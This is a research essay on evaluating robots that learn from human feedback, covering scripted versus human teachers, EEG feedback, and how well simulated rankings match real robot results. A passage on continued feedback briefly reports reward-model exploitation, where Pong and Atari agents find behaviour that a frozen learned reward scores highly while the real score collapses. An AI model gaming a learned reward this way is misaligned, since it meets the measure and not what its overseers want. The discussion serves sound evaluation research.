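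Seven people taught a simulated arm and seven taught a real one; two people did both. The decoders' balanced accuracy, which averages the two shares in the earlier table, was 91% in simulation and 90% with the real arm. The simulated arm chose the right movement in 89% of 90 trials and the real arm in 92% of 60, compared with 33% for guessing. The arms' results partly reflect initial training before each session, when the researchers trained the program with another person's gestures and perfect simulated feedback, three times for each gesture. The simulated arm made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first, which is better evidence that it learned from the live signals. The researchers also tested one participant without the initial training and report that learning was stable.

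Kim and colleagues in Bremen trained a robot arm to match the intent of the person in the room. In the sessions with the real arm, participants freely chose which gesture to make, so the researchers had to check video afterwards to see whether the arm had made the right movement. They trained each decoder on brain activity recorded while the same person watched the same arm, which took about 48 minutes for the real one. The task was much easier than carrying a can past obstacles, because the arm only had to choose among three ready-made movements, each clearly right or wrong.

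*Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020), which reports a later experiment by the same group, describes how a mistake by the hand-tracking sensor can teach the arm the wrong response even if the brain signal is decoded perfectly. Suppose a person gestures left, the sensor records a gesture to the right, and the arm happens to move left. The person is satisfied and produces no ErrP. The decoder reads this correctly, and the program learns that a gesture to the right means "move left", because it applies the person's judgment to a gesture the person did not make. Replayed recordings carry the same risk if nobody has matched them to the arm's actions.

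### The authors' limits and plans

Kim and colleagues at Korea University acknowledge that decoder accuracy varies between people. They also say that their results on the weight are not definitive and that the best weight may depend on the task and the decoder. They propose starting with a low weight, so that the arm explores, and raising it as training progresses. They leave real-world deployment with closed-loop EEG to future work, as does the thesis. They don't list the lack of a clearance measure, or the fact that no participant watched the arm, as limits on their claim of alignment.

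Live feedback would greatly change the experiment. At a real arm's speed, one person would have to watch for more than ten hours to cover five seeds. An ErrP also appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after the event, and an arm that takes twenty actions a second would take four to ten more in that time. The Bremen group could measure from the start of each movement and leave at least a second between movements. But an arm carrying a can past a bottle moves continuously, so the program would have to work out which part of the movement the person disliked.

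## Whether a scripted teacher can stand in for a person

Few experimenters can ask somebody to watch a robot for ten hours, so most use a scripted teacher to give the feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short video clips. At that speed, 700 comparisons take 35 to 58 minutes, which is manageable for one policy, but comparing algorithms fairly requires many policies. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested two algorithms on four tasks with six kinds of teacher. Each combination had ten training runs, which makes 80 runs for each kind of teacher. If every run needed 700 answers at four seconds each, a person would need about 62 hours to stand in for one kind of teacher.

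A program also applies the same standard to every method, whereas a person who has already taught one robot is more practised or more bored when teaching the next. Experimenters know the program's reward, so they can compute how well a trained policy does by it, but they can't look up a person's reward in the same way.

### A teacher with faults

Earlier experiments often used a perfect teacher, which always picks the clip with the higher return. Lee and colleagues consider this unrealistic and add five faults. Their scripted teacher compares two clips, X and Y, each H steps long, and picks Y with probability

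$$P(Y\succ X)=\frac{\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^{Y}\Big)}{\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^{X}\Big)+\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^{Y}\Big)}$$

where r is the reward that the experimenters programmed. This is the Bradley-Terry model with two additions. The number β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At zero it guesses, and as β grows it approaches the perfect teacher. The number γ makes the teacher short-sighted. At γ = 0.9, each step counts 10% less than the step after it, so the end of the clip dominates.

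Simple rules simulate the other three faults. If both clips have returns below a threshold δ_skip, the teacher gives no answer and the program discards the pair. If the two returns differ by less than δ_equal, the teacher answers "equal". Otherwise it chooses by the formula, then reverses its choice with probability ε, as if a person had pressed the wrong key.

Two clips of the can might each last 40 steps, with a reward of −1 for every step the can spends within ten centimetres of the bottle. In clip X, the can is that close for the first ten steps and then moves clear. In clip Y, it is that close only for the last four steps. The returns are −10 and −4, so the perfect teacher picks Y.

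| Teacher | Setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | β infinite, γ = 1 | Y |
| Random choice | β = 1 | Y 99.8% of the time |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | X |
| Mistakes | ε = 0.1 | Y 90% of the time |
| Skipping | δ_skip = −3 | None |
| Ties | δ_equal = 7 | Equal |

The short-sighted teacher picks X because the ten early steps have shrunk to a total of −0.28, while the four late ones still add up to −3.44. The random teacher almost always picks Y here, but that depends on the units of the reward. If the penalty were 0.1 per step, the same β would give Y only 65% of the time. Readers can therefore tell little from β about how careful a teacher is unless the experimenters also report the scale of the reward.

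Lee and colleagues tested one fault at a time on two simulated walking robots and two simulated arm tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly well when the teacher answered perfectly, skipped pairs or declared ties. They often did badly with the two teachers that gave wrong answers, one through random choice and the other through mistakes. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that treats every answer as slightly uncertain, did not help. On a four-legged walking robot, teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties worked better than one that answered every question perfectly. This may be because forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips taught the reward model a distinction that was not worth learning.

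### What the model leaves out

All five faults distort one fixed reward, which the program computes from exact numbers, whereas people judge from what they can see. Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for large torques from their simulated robot tasks because somebody watching a video can't see torques. Similarly, a video taken from the front may not show whether the can passed three centimetres behind the bottle or twelve. People would make many mistakes on such pairs and few on others, but ε makes mistakes equally likely on every pair. If people consistently overlook near misses behind the bottle, training on more of their answers will only reinforce the lesson that the arm may pass there.

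The formula also adds up the steps of a clip as if the teacher judged each one without remembering the others. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, write the return as

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=f(h_t,s_t,a_t)$$

where h is a hidden state that changes with everything the person has seen so far. It might represent their mood, or whether the robot has done things in the right order. A near miss at the start could make someone judge the rest of the run more harshly. Early and colleagues also mention the peak-end rule, a finding from psychology that people's memory of an experience depends heavily on its most intense moment and its end. Short-sightedness in the scripted teacher covers only the end. Someone who remembers one step at one centimetre from the bottle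 may dislike that clip more than one with ten steps at nine centimetres, although the reward above ranks them the other way.

Early and colleagues used scripted teachers and list three ways these differed from people. The program supplied exact returns, while people find comparisons easier. It labelled everything, while people have time to label only a small share. Its labels also had no noise unless the researchers added some. They simulated the noise and left the other two differences for later work.

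A scripted teacher that uses one formula also simulates only one person, so it leaves out disagreement between people. Christiano and colleagues suspect that disagreement between contractors who labelled the same training run was one reason human feedback did worse than scripted feedback in some of their video-game experiments.

### Scripted and human answers compared

In eight simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained policies on 700 comparisons made by people, and on 350, 700 or 1,400 made by a perfect scripted teacher. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, human answers were clearly better. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this seems to have guided learning better than the similar bonus in the benchmark's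 reward. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the scripted results average five. One of the researchers also gave the human answers for two of the tasks.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, compared human and scripted answers on nine video games, using demonstrations as well as preferences. Human answers did better than scripted ones in one game, clearly worse in three and about the same in most of the rest. The researchers attribute much of the shortfall to annotators trying to guide the player by preferring clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model then rewarded that behaviour for its own sake, and the player got stuck repeating it. Similarly, in the can example, if someone approves whenever the arm swings towards the open side of the table, the arm may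 learn to stay there.

Both studies are old, and people have since compared the two kinds of teacher using newer methods. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts from about ten labelled pairs of clips. The program uses a pretrained video model to find similar clips among thousands of unlabelled ones and copies the preferences to them. It then trains a policy on stored data, without new trial and error. The team tested human labels on seven simulated datasets, three from walking and hopping robots and four from a robot arm that opens a door, opens a drawer, slides a plate or sweeps a puck into a hole. The first column of results below comes from a separate check in the paper, in which the policy learned from the same data with every reward set to zero.

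| Dataset | No reward information | Scripted teacher | Human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Open door | 59.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Open drawer | 61.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Slide plate | 38.4 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep puck | 46.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 54.2 | 78.6 | 75.5 |

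The averages are only a rough summary because they mix success rates for the arm with normalised scores for the walking robots. On average, human labels gave about 87% of the improvement that scripted labels gave. The two teachers scored almost the same on the four arm tasks, at 67.2 and 67.6. Most of the overall gap comes from one walking dataset, where the score fell from 108.1 with scripted labels to 90.8 with human labels, which was worse than using no reward information. The difference is too large to be explained by variation across the five training seeds. But if the program had only ten labelled pairs, as in the main experiments, a couple of unusual answers could have caused it.

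Four people without a robotics background labelled the arm tasks. The labels for the walking robots came from a dataset that other researchers published in 2023, and Luu and colleagues don't say how many people produced them. This is a small sample to support a claim that scripted teachers are realistic. The comparison also leaves out an eighth dataset from the paper's main experiments, which would have made the scripted teacher look worse. None of the methods worked with scripted labels on that dataset, even in large quantities, so Luu and colleagues used human labels instead.

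In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) also found that one of the three methods they tested on walking robots performed much worse with labels from a scripted teacher than with human labels. The other two changed little. Anyone who tested the first method only with a scripted teacher would have underestimated it. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of labels should not be treated "interchangeably".

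A scripted teacher can also make a method look better than it would with real people. QuickLAP's scripted phrases did this for its language-only version, which fell behind the full method once non-experts used their own words.

Even the human labels in these comparisons are weak evidence of what people want. An and colleagues followed the protocol of the 2023 dataset, in which researchers define the desirable behaviour, such as the hopping robot keeping its balance and not falling, and tell the labeller to judge by it. Christiano and colleagues also gave contractors a description of each task. Like the QuickLAP studies, these studies tested how well people convey a goal they were given, which is easier to script than a preference of their own.

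### Teaching a robot that is still learning

A scripted teacher can answer questions about new clips as the policy changes. Continued feedback like this, whether from a person or a program, can correct failures that arise when the reward model stops learning. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on endlessly. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on reward models that had stopped learning. In three games, the agents found behaviour that the model scored highly while their real game score collapsed.

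People, however, also change how they judge. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had people online give feedback to a virtual dog. People tended to praise a performance if the dog had been doing worse before, and to criticise the same performance if the dog had been doing as well or better. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore interpret feedback as a judgement of an action relative to the robot's current standard. Reinforcement learning has a name for this quantity, the advantage:

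$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

Q is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V is the expected return from s if the policy chooses the action. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) makes an action more likely in proportion to the person's feedback, where a standard algorithm would use the advantage, Q − V.

If the arm's usual deliveries are worth −95 to the person, a delivery worth −85 is ten points better than expected and earns praise. Once the usual delivery is worth −75, the same movement earns criticism. A scripted teacher that reports the reward gives −85 both times. If a learner treats a real person's relative feedback as if it were a fixed reward, its reward shrinks as it improves, because people stop praising what they have come to expect.

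Comparisons suffer less from this problem. Someone who judges two clips against the same expectation subtracts the same amount from both, so the difference between them doesn't change. The scripted teacher in *B-Pref* is therefore a better substitute for people who compare clips than for people who praise the robot, push it or wince at it.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) found a similar effect with corrections. The 60 people in the experiment supervised a robot that picked up and placed objects, and they tended to correct an incompetent robot too little and a competent one too much. A scripted teacher that corrects every close pass would not reproduce either habit. Correcting too little is worse for learning, because the robot is least competent early in training. If the program takes silence as approval, it will learn from uncorrected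 mistakes as if people had approved them.

Feedback may also concern what the robot should do next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by rewarding either the robot or a particular object in the kitchen. People used rewards to comment on what the robot had done and to guide its next action, for example by rewarding an object it had not yet picked up. An ordinary learning algorithm would credit such a reward to the robot's last action. The researchers then added a separate way to give guidance, and the robot learned faster in a second study. The annotators who led the video-game players astray may similarly have meant "go on" when they gave feedback that the program treated as "this is good".

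A person also learns what the robot responds to, and will push harder next time if a gentle push has no effect. People tire, so their share of mistakes may grow during a session, while a scripted teacher's ε stays constant. They also move, and this can change the clearance they are judging, as when they lean back from the approaching can, or even the task, as when they reach for the bottle.

### When the teacher and the score use the same reward

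In a typical experiment, the scripted teacher answers according to a reward function chosen by the experimenters, a program estimates that function from the answers, and the experimenters use the original function to score the policy trained on the estimate. A high score shows that the program recovered the chosen function, whether or not that function reflects what any person wants.

The gap is easy to state in terms of regret. Let r be the programmed reward and H a real person's reward, and let Δ be the largest difference between the returns that any one policy earns under the two. Then

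$$\text{regret}_H(\pi)\le\text{regret}_r(\pi)+2\Delta$$

Replacing H with r changes the returns of the best policy and the robot's policy by at most Δ each, and no policy can beat the best one under r. The experiment measures the first term on the right but provides no information about Δ.

In the earlier example, a robot whose reward subtracted only 0.5 for a close step, where the person's subtracted 3, took the short route. If a scripted teacher had taught it that reward, its regret under the scripted reward would be zero, and the paper would report complete success. Its regret for the person would still be 140. (Δ is 150 if these are the only two routes, so the formula allows a regret of up to 300.)

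Replacing the scripted teacher with a person solves only part of the problem if the game's score is still the measure of success. In Montezuma's Revenge, one of the games that Ibarz and colleagues used, the human annotator penalised the character's death, but the game's score does not. They count that difference as a fault in the learned reward. This is reasonable if the aim is a high score. If the aim is to learn what the annotator wants, the penalty is evidence of the annotator's preference, and the score is the wrong measure to test against.

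Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They use known rewards to measure performance, but say their method would be useful in practice where no such reward exists. In those cases they could evaluate the result only by watching the behaviour. For example, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and published the videos. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, so the robot learned something that somebody wanted, but no independent judge assessed the result.

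Researchers who use scripted teachers can reply that recovering a known reward is a necessary first test. If a method can't find a reward from thousands of perfect answers, it is very unlikely to find one from a few hundred human answers. A scripted test also makes failures easier to explain. Ibarz and colleagues point out that with scripted labels, a policy can fail because the reward model doesn't fit the answers or because the learner doesn't maximise the learned reward. With human labels, it can also fail because the labels are wrong or because the person's reward differs from the score. An experimenter who begins with people can't easily tell which of these four problems caused a failure.

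This defence is mostly right, but "necessary" is too strong. Human labels worked on the hopping dataset where scripted ones failed, and they made a failing method work in An and colleagues' tests. People asked to look for balance may give a signal that is easier to learn from than the benchmark's formula. A failure with a scripted teacher is therefore a reason to look for the cause before discarding the method.

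Success with a scripted teacher shows that the method can turn a certain number of answers, with a certain error rate, into a policy that scores well on this kind of reward. In the can example, it might show that 200 comparisons are enough to teach the arm a ten-centimetre margin even if one answer in ten is wrong, which is useful to know before asking people to make the comparisons.

### Using a scripted teacher well

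The experimenter can begin by fitting the teacher to a small pilot study. People compare pairs of clips, and some pairs appear twice. If a person gives the intended answer with probability p each time, independently, they agree with themselves with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 82% on easy pairs therefore implies p = 0.9, or an ε of 0.1. Harder pairs then give β. Leaving out short-sightedness, skips and ties, the teacher picks the better clip with probability

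$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}$$

where d is the difference in return. If people pick the better clip 74% of the time when d is 2, the fraction must be 0.8, and β is about 0.69. Pairs in which the near miss comes early in one clip and late in the other would show how short-sighted people are. Repeated pairs can't reveal a mistake that someone makes every time, such as misjudging depth. For that, the experimenter has to compare answers with the clearance that the simulator recorded.

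The reward also needs fitting, preferably for each person separately. If half the people always choose the wide route and the other half always choose the short one, the pooled answers look like coin tosses. Fitting one teacher to them would give a β of zero, meaning no preference between the routes, even though everyone in the pilot had a firm one. Two teachers with opposite preferences would reproduce everyone's choices.

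Next, the experimenter can vary the faults around the fitted values. Lee and colleagues changed one fault at a time to isolate its effect, and note that others could combine them. For an interactive robot, faults that their model lacks are also worth adding, such as an ε that rises from 0.05 to 0.2 over a session, mistakes that occur only when the can is behind the bottle, or a teacher that praises a run only if it beats the average of the last ten. If one method wins with all of these teachers, its lead probably doesn't depend on how people err. If the winner changes with the teacher, the experimenter knows which human habit to measure before choosing a method.

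The final test should use real people who did not take part in the pilot. The experimenter fixes the method and its settings beforehand, has each participant teach the arm with live feedback, and then asks them to choose between the resulting policy and a baseline without knowing which is which. The scripted reward should play no part in the score, so a high return under it should not outweigh the participants' preference for the baseline.

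## From the simulator to a real robot beside a real person

Participants who choose between two policies in simulation have only watched an arm on a screen. To extend the result to a real robot, the experimenter has to test separately whether a policy trained in simulation works on hardware and whether policies rank in the same order on hardware as in simulation.

In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes automatically from videos of real ones. They trained a policy entirely in simulation to control two arms that open a bin, drop a cup in and close it. It succeeded in 97% of simulated runs but in none on the real arms. They also tested three policies, trained on real demonstrations, on putting a bowl on a plate and a cup in the bowl. These succeeded in 34%, 64% and 0% of simulated runs, but in 100%, 100% and 40% of real ones. The simulated rates predicted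 the real rates poorly, but the policy that did worst in simulation on the second task also did worst in reality.

### What changes when the can is real

Contact is hard to simulate, partly because a physics engine has to be given friction values. In SimFoundry, a vision-language model estimates each object's mass and friction. If the can is more slippery in reality than in simulation, it may swivel in the gripper and stick out towards the bottle.

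In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) replayed movements recorded on a real robot in a simulator matched to that robot. They found that a small error in an object's starting position could change the moment of contact and make a movement that had worked on the robot fail in simulation. When this happened, their program shifted the object slightly and tried again, until the replay worked or the program reached a retry limit.

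A real arm may also misjudge where the bottle is. There is a delay between the camera image and the movement, and the joints don't follow commands perfectly. Ranawaka and colleagues set their controller's gains higher in simulation to reduce this tracking error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arm moves at half a metre per second and reacts 60 milliseconds late. The can travels another 3 cm before it turns away from the bottle. With a 2 cm error in the bottle's estimated position as well, a 12 cm clearance could shrink to 7 cm. The arm would still deliver the can, so the success rate would not show the lost clearance.

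Engineers prepare a policy for such differences by varying the simulation during training. Ranawaka and colleagues varied surface materials and camera positions, and also trained on altered versions of the objects. In the bin task, they compared training on the original objects alone with training that added one, three or nine altered versions. Success rates on the real robot were 0%, 9%, 45% and 28%, respectively. Simulated success with the original objects stayed at 97% or 98%, so the simulated scores alone gave no reason to prefer any of the four policies.

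### Three measures of agreement

Let x_i be the real success rate of policy i and y_i its simulated success rate, for N policies. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a rising straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The bars denote averages. A value of 1 means a perfect line, though not that the two rates are equal.

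The rank correlation, also called Spearman's ρ, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. Without ties it simplifies to

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where d_i is the difference between policy i's two ranks.

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how much a wrong order matters. For each policy, a program looks for other policies that simulation and hardware place on different sides of it, takes the largest gap in real success among them, and averages these gaps:

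$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\Big[\,|x_i-x_j|\cdot\mathbb{1}\big(\mathbb{1}[y_i<y_j]\neq\mathbb{1}[x_i<x_j]\big)\Big]$$

The outer bracket is 1 when the orders differ and 0 otherwise. Zero is the best possible value.

Suppose an experimenter has trained three policies to carry the can, with these invented success rates:

| Reward used in training | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
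| Sparse | 20% | 10% |
| Dense | 85% | 70% |
| Learned from people | 80% | 80% |

The Pearson correlation between the simulation and hardware results is 0.98, but the simulation ranks the dense reward first, while on hardware the learned reward is better by ten points. The rank correlation is only 0.5, and the MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3, or 0.067. Pearson's r is high because the sparse-reward policy is far below the other two in both columns, which outweighs the error in ranking those two. An experimenter who used this simulation to find out whether human feedback beats a good dense reward would draw the wrong conclusion.

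### How well simulated rankings matched real ones in 2026

Ranawaka and colleagues ran each policy 25 times per task in simulation and 25 times on hardware. Five policies attempted four easier tasks, and three attempted three harder ones. Four of the five were vision-language-action models, large neural policies that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The fifth, DreamZero, is a related type called a world-action model. Across the seven tasks, the mean Pearson correlation was 0.911 and the mean MMRV was 0.018. The mean correlation for the same policies was more than 0.59 lower in PolaRiS, an earlier system for reconstructing scenes. PolaRiS works better when policies get a little extra training in its simulator, but the comparison left out that training.

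With only three policies, a high correlation is weak evidence. If the real and simulated scores were unrelated and normally distributed, r would still be 0.88 or more about 16% of the time. In the bin task, the three policies' simulated success rates were 0%, 4% and 0%, which means one success in 75 runs. The reported correlation of 0.910 on that task depends on that one success, because without it all three simulated scores would be zero and r would be undefined.

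A bigger problem in applying these results to the can is that the policies in that comparison had learned from real robot data, whereas experiments on learned rewards usually train the policy in the simulator. Other results from Ranawaka and colleagues suggest that this difference matters. One model trained on simulated demonstrations of putting a marker in a drawer succeeded 60% of the time in simulation but 20% on the robot. When the same model was trained on real demonstrations, the rates were reversed. The paper gives six policies for this task, including a second model and versions trained on both kinds of data. Across all six, the correlation between success in simulation and on the robot works out at 0.31, compared with 0.915 for the three in the main comparison. A policy trained in a simulator can learn behavior that works only there, and two rewards may encourage such behavior to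 different degrees.

Wang and colleagues trained separate copies of six vision-language-action models, one on about 3,500 real demonstrations and the other on a similar number of simulated ones. They ran each copy trained on real data 20 times per task on a two-armed humanoid, and each copy trained on simulated data 200 times per task in simulation. Over seven tasks, the real and simulated success rates differed by 2.13 percentage points on average and by at most 7, and the overall ranking of the models was the same. The result shows that a model which learns well from real data also learns well from matching simulated data. No policy was moved from the simulator to the robot, so the result doesn't show whether a particular policy would still work after that move.

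The six models also formed two groups, with real success rates of 54% to 66% and 2% to 7%. A simulator that gave every good policy the same high score and every bad policy the same low score would have a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with these results. Agreement within the upper group is more informative for comparing two decent rewards. The simulation did preserve the order within that group, although the top two models were only about two points apart on the robot and less than one point apart in simulation.

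### Simulators made of video, and judges that watch it

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network instead of a physics engine as its simulator. The network generates the next camera images from the previous ones and the robot's action, and it learned from DROID, a large collection of recordings of real robot arms. The researchers ran eight policies inside the generated video, starting from the opening images of real trials in RoboArena, a benchmark that ranks policies by comparing them on real robots in many places. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, scored each run's progress from 0 to 5. Over 4,186 runs, the scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with RoboArena's leaderboard. The rank correlation fell to 0.922 when runs were scored only as success or failure. Objects sometimes disappear from the generated video, and when that happens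 a progress score still gives the policy credit for what it did beforehand.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the opening images to resemble places such as a spacecraft or a mine, and still found a correlation of 0.970. But they compared these runs with the ordinary leaderboard, so the result shows that a new background hardly changed the ranking. It doesn't show how the policies would rank in a real mine. Generated video also contains no list of object positions, so in the can example a program would have to estimate the clearance from the images.

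R2S-Eval also uses vision-language models as judges, but they assess how the robot moved as well as whether it succeeded. A model describes each simulated run's smoothness, continuity, progress and visible control of contact and effort. It then compares two descriptions and picks the better run. The Bradley-Terry model turns many such choices into a ranking. Averaged over eight judge models, the rankings had a rank correlation of 0.957 with real success rates.

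Wang and colleagues compared the models' choices with people's. Three annotators watched 200 pairs of videos under the same protocol as the models, and the majority decided which video was better. The eight models agreed with the majority on 88.5% to 93.0% of pairs, averaging 90.9%. On LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark, the average was 82.9%. The order of the videos had some effect. When the researchers swapped the two videos, the models kept their choice in 91.5% of cases.

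This comes closer than a success rate to measuring what the person at the table cares about. A success rate would count a jerky delivery and a smooth one equally, while the judge could tell them apart. But the annotators watched simulated videos and followed a protocol that the researchers had written. Nobody compared their choices with those of people watching the same policies on the real robot.

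### Making a simulator agree better

The highest correlations come from researchers testing their own systems. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) instead compares three existing simulators, using five policies and nine tabletop tasks. The researchers varied the scene's appearance and layout, the instruction's wording and the objects to be handled. They ran 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones.

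| Simulator | Pearson r | Rank correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after fine-tuning the policies in it | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.015 |

The averages hide large differences. VLA-Arena's rank correlation between simulation and reality was 1 when the researchers changed the wording and 0 when they changed the appearance. An experimenter who plans to move the bottle around therefore needs the correlation for layout changes, which was 0.90 for REALM, 0.80 for VLA-Arena and 0.30 for SIMPLER.

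The first step is to choose a simulator in which the changes that most hurt performance are the same as in reality. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most and changes in appearance least, and REALM was the only simulator that reproduced the full ranking. The second step is to train each policy briefly on demonstrations from the simulator before testing it there. This training adapts the policy to the simulator's images and physics, so a low score is more likely to reflect a real weakness. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the policies' sensitivity to changes matched reality less well than with no extra training, perhaps because they had begun to memorise the simulated task.

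The best amount may differ elsewhere. The researchers found it by comparing each version with the real results, so anyone tuning a new simulator this way has to run real trials first.

### Small samples and results that don't repeat

The real results are uncertain too. For each kind of change, the recipe's real-world score for a policy comes from five trials of each task, or about 45 in total. If two policies each truly succeed half the time, their measured rates will differ by more than ten points in about a third of comparisons. A low correlation may therefore be partly due to chance variation in the real trials rather than to the simulator.

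In their November 2026 review, *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues collect several warnings of this kind. In one lab, a policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, but after somebody reorganised the lab, it failed all eight trials from the same starting positions. When other researchers repeated 100 simulated episodes with the same random seeds, 22 had a different outcome, although the total number of successes was the same. Choosing the best of 27 evaluations of 100 episodes each overstated the winner's success rate by 9.8 percentage points.

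The review also describes a statistical analysis of RoboArena, the benchmark that RoboWorld's scores match closely. The analysis showed with 90% confidence that two ranking models, including the one behind the leaderboard, put a pair of policies in the wrong order within a subset of four. A simulator that ranked that pair correctly could therefore score lower on agreement with the leaderboard. Vision-language models can also be poor judges. On a test called FailBench, the best of thirteen detectors built on such models had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 at judging whether a robot had succeeded. This doesn't contradict the agreement in R2S-Eval, because judging success is harder than judging which of two runs looks better. But it is a reason to check a judge on the task it will be used for.

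Li and colleagues list five things that evaluations rarely or inconsistently report: the link between simulation and reality, cost, variation between runs, how often the judge is wrong, and whether the system under test could consult the judge. They also recommend practices from careful hardware studies, such as alternating the policies under comparison without telling the evaluator which one is running. Alternating matters for the can because, if the experimenter tests the dense reward in the morning and the learned reward in the afternoon, a camera bumped in between could decide the result.

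### Nobody at the table

None of the four comparisons describes a task with a person in the robot's workspace.

| Study | Policies | Real trials | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranawaka and colleagues | 5 | 25 per policy and task | Completion of the whole task, or of its later steps |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | Those behind the RoboArena leaderboard | Progress through the task |
| Wang and colleagues | 6 | 20 per policy and task | Completion and, in simulated videos, how well the robot moved |
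| *A Practical Recipe* | 5 | 5 per policy, task and kind of change | Completion |

Only R2S-Eval scored the movement itself, and it tested those scores mainly by comparing them with success rates. None of the studies measured comfort, trust or how much room a person wanted.

A high correlation for success therefore doesn't carry over to these. Suppose policy A takes the short route and delivers the can in 95% of runs, while policy B takes the wide route and delivers it in 90%. A simulator that predicts both figures exactly ranks the policies correctly by success, but the person at the table still prefers policy B.

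The same measures could be used for what the person does care about. If x_i is the share of real runs that deliver the can and stay at least ten centimetres from every obstacle, and y_i is the same share in simulation, the measures would show whether the simulator ranks policies correctly on clearance. I expect clearance to transfer better than grasping, because once the can is in the air, clearance depends more on sensing and control than on friction. Measuring comfort would require human participants in both settings, with x_i as the share of people beside the arm who choose policy i and y_i as the share who choose it on a screen.

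### People in simulators and beside real arms

In studies with live participants and simulated robots, the participants have mostly taught or operated the robots. QuickLAP's participants corrected a simulated arm and taught a simulated car, but the behaviour they were to teach was fixed in advance. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) let an operator steer a robot inside generated video, which ran at 15 frames a second for more than ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. Policies trained on demonstrations from the video did about as well as policies trained on the same number of real demonstrations. At 15 frames a second, a participant could also watch a policy act and object to it, but people in this study only supplied demonstrations.

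The Bremen experiments with gestures and brain signals come closest to directly comparing people facing a simulated arm and a real one. The arm did about equally well in both settings, with no measurable loss from the move to hardware. But the groups were small and every movement was clearly right or wrong, so the results are little help in judging how close a can may comfortably pass to a person.

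In other studies, people have worked with physical robot arms. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses human intervention while a Franka arm learns three tasks that involve a lot of contact. An intervention shows that the movement needed changing, but the reason might be that the task was about to fail or that the movement was unpleasant to stand next to. In a user study at Delft, non-experts taught a robot their own preferences for picking up and placing objects. This is closer to the case of the can, because people taught the robot how they wanted the task done, not only how to complete it. To test simulation with either design, the experimenter would also have to train a policy in a simulator on the same people's feedback and let them compare the two policies on the physical arm.

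### Four tests in order

An experimenter can approach the real table in stages, each of which supports a somewhat larger claim.

| Test | Claim that a good result supports | Result that should stop the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted teacher in simulation | The method can learn a known rule, such as a ten-centimetre margin, from a given number of answers with a given error rate | The policy does no better than one trained on shuffled feedback |
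| Live person watching a simulation | People can teach the arm what they want to see on a screen | Participants, choosing blind, don't prefer the policy they taught to one trained on a good hand-written reward |
| Hardware with nobody nearby | The real arm delivers the can and keeps the margin despite real friction, sensing and delay | The arm hits something, often breaks the margin, or ranks below a policy it beat in simulation |
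| Hardware with the person whose wishes it learned | This arm moves as this person wants, on this table, at this time | The person prefers the baseline, moves away or presses the stop button |

A tie with the hand-written reward at the second stage is useful because the simpler policy can then go on to the hardware tests without anyone collecting more feedback. It also means that the word "aligned" applies to both policies or to neither.

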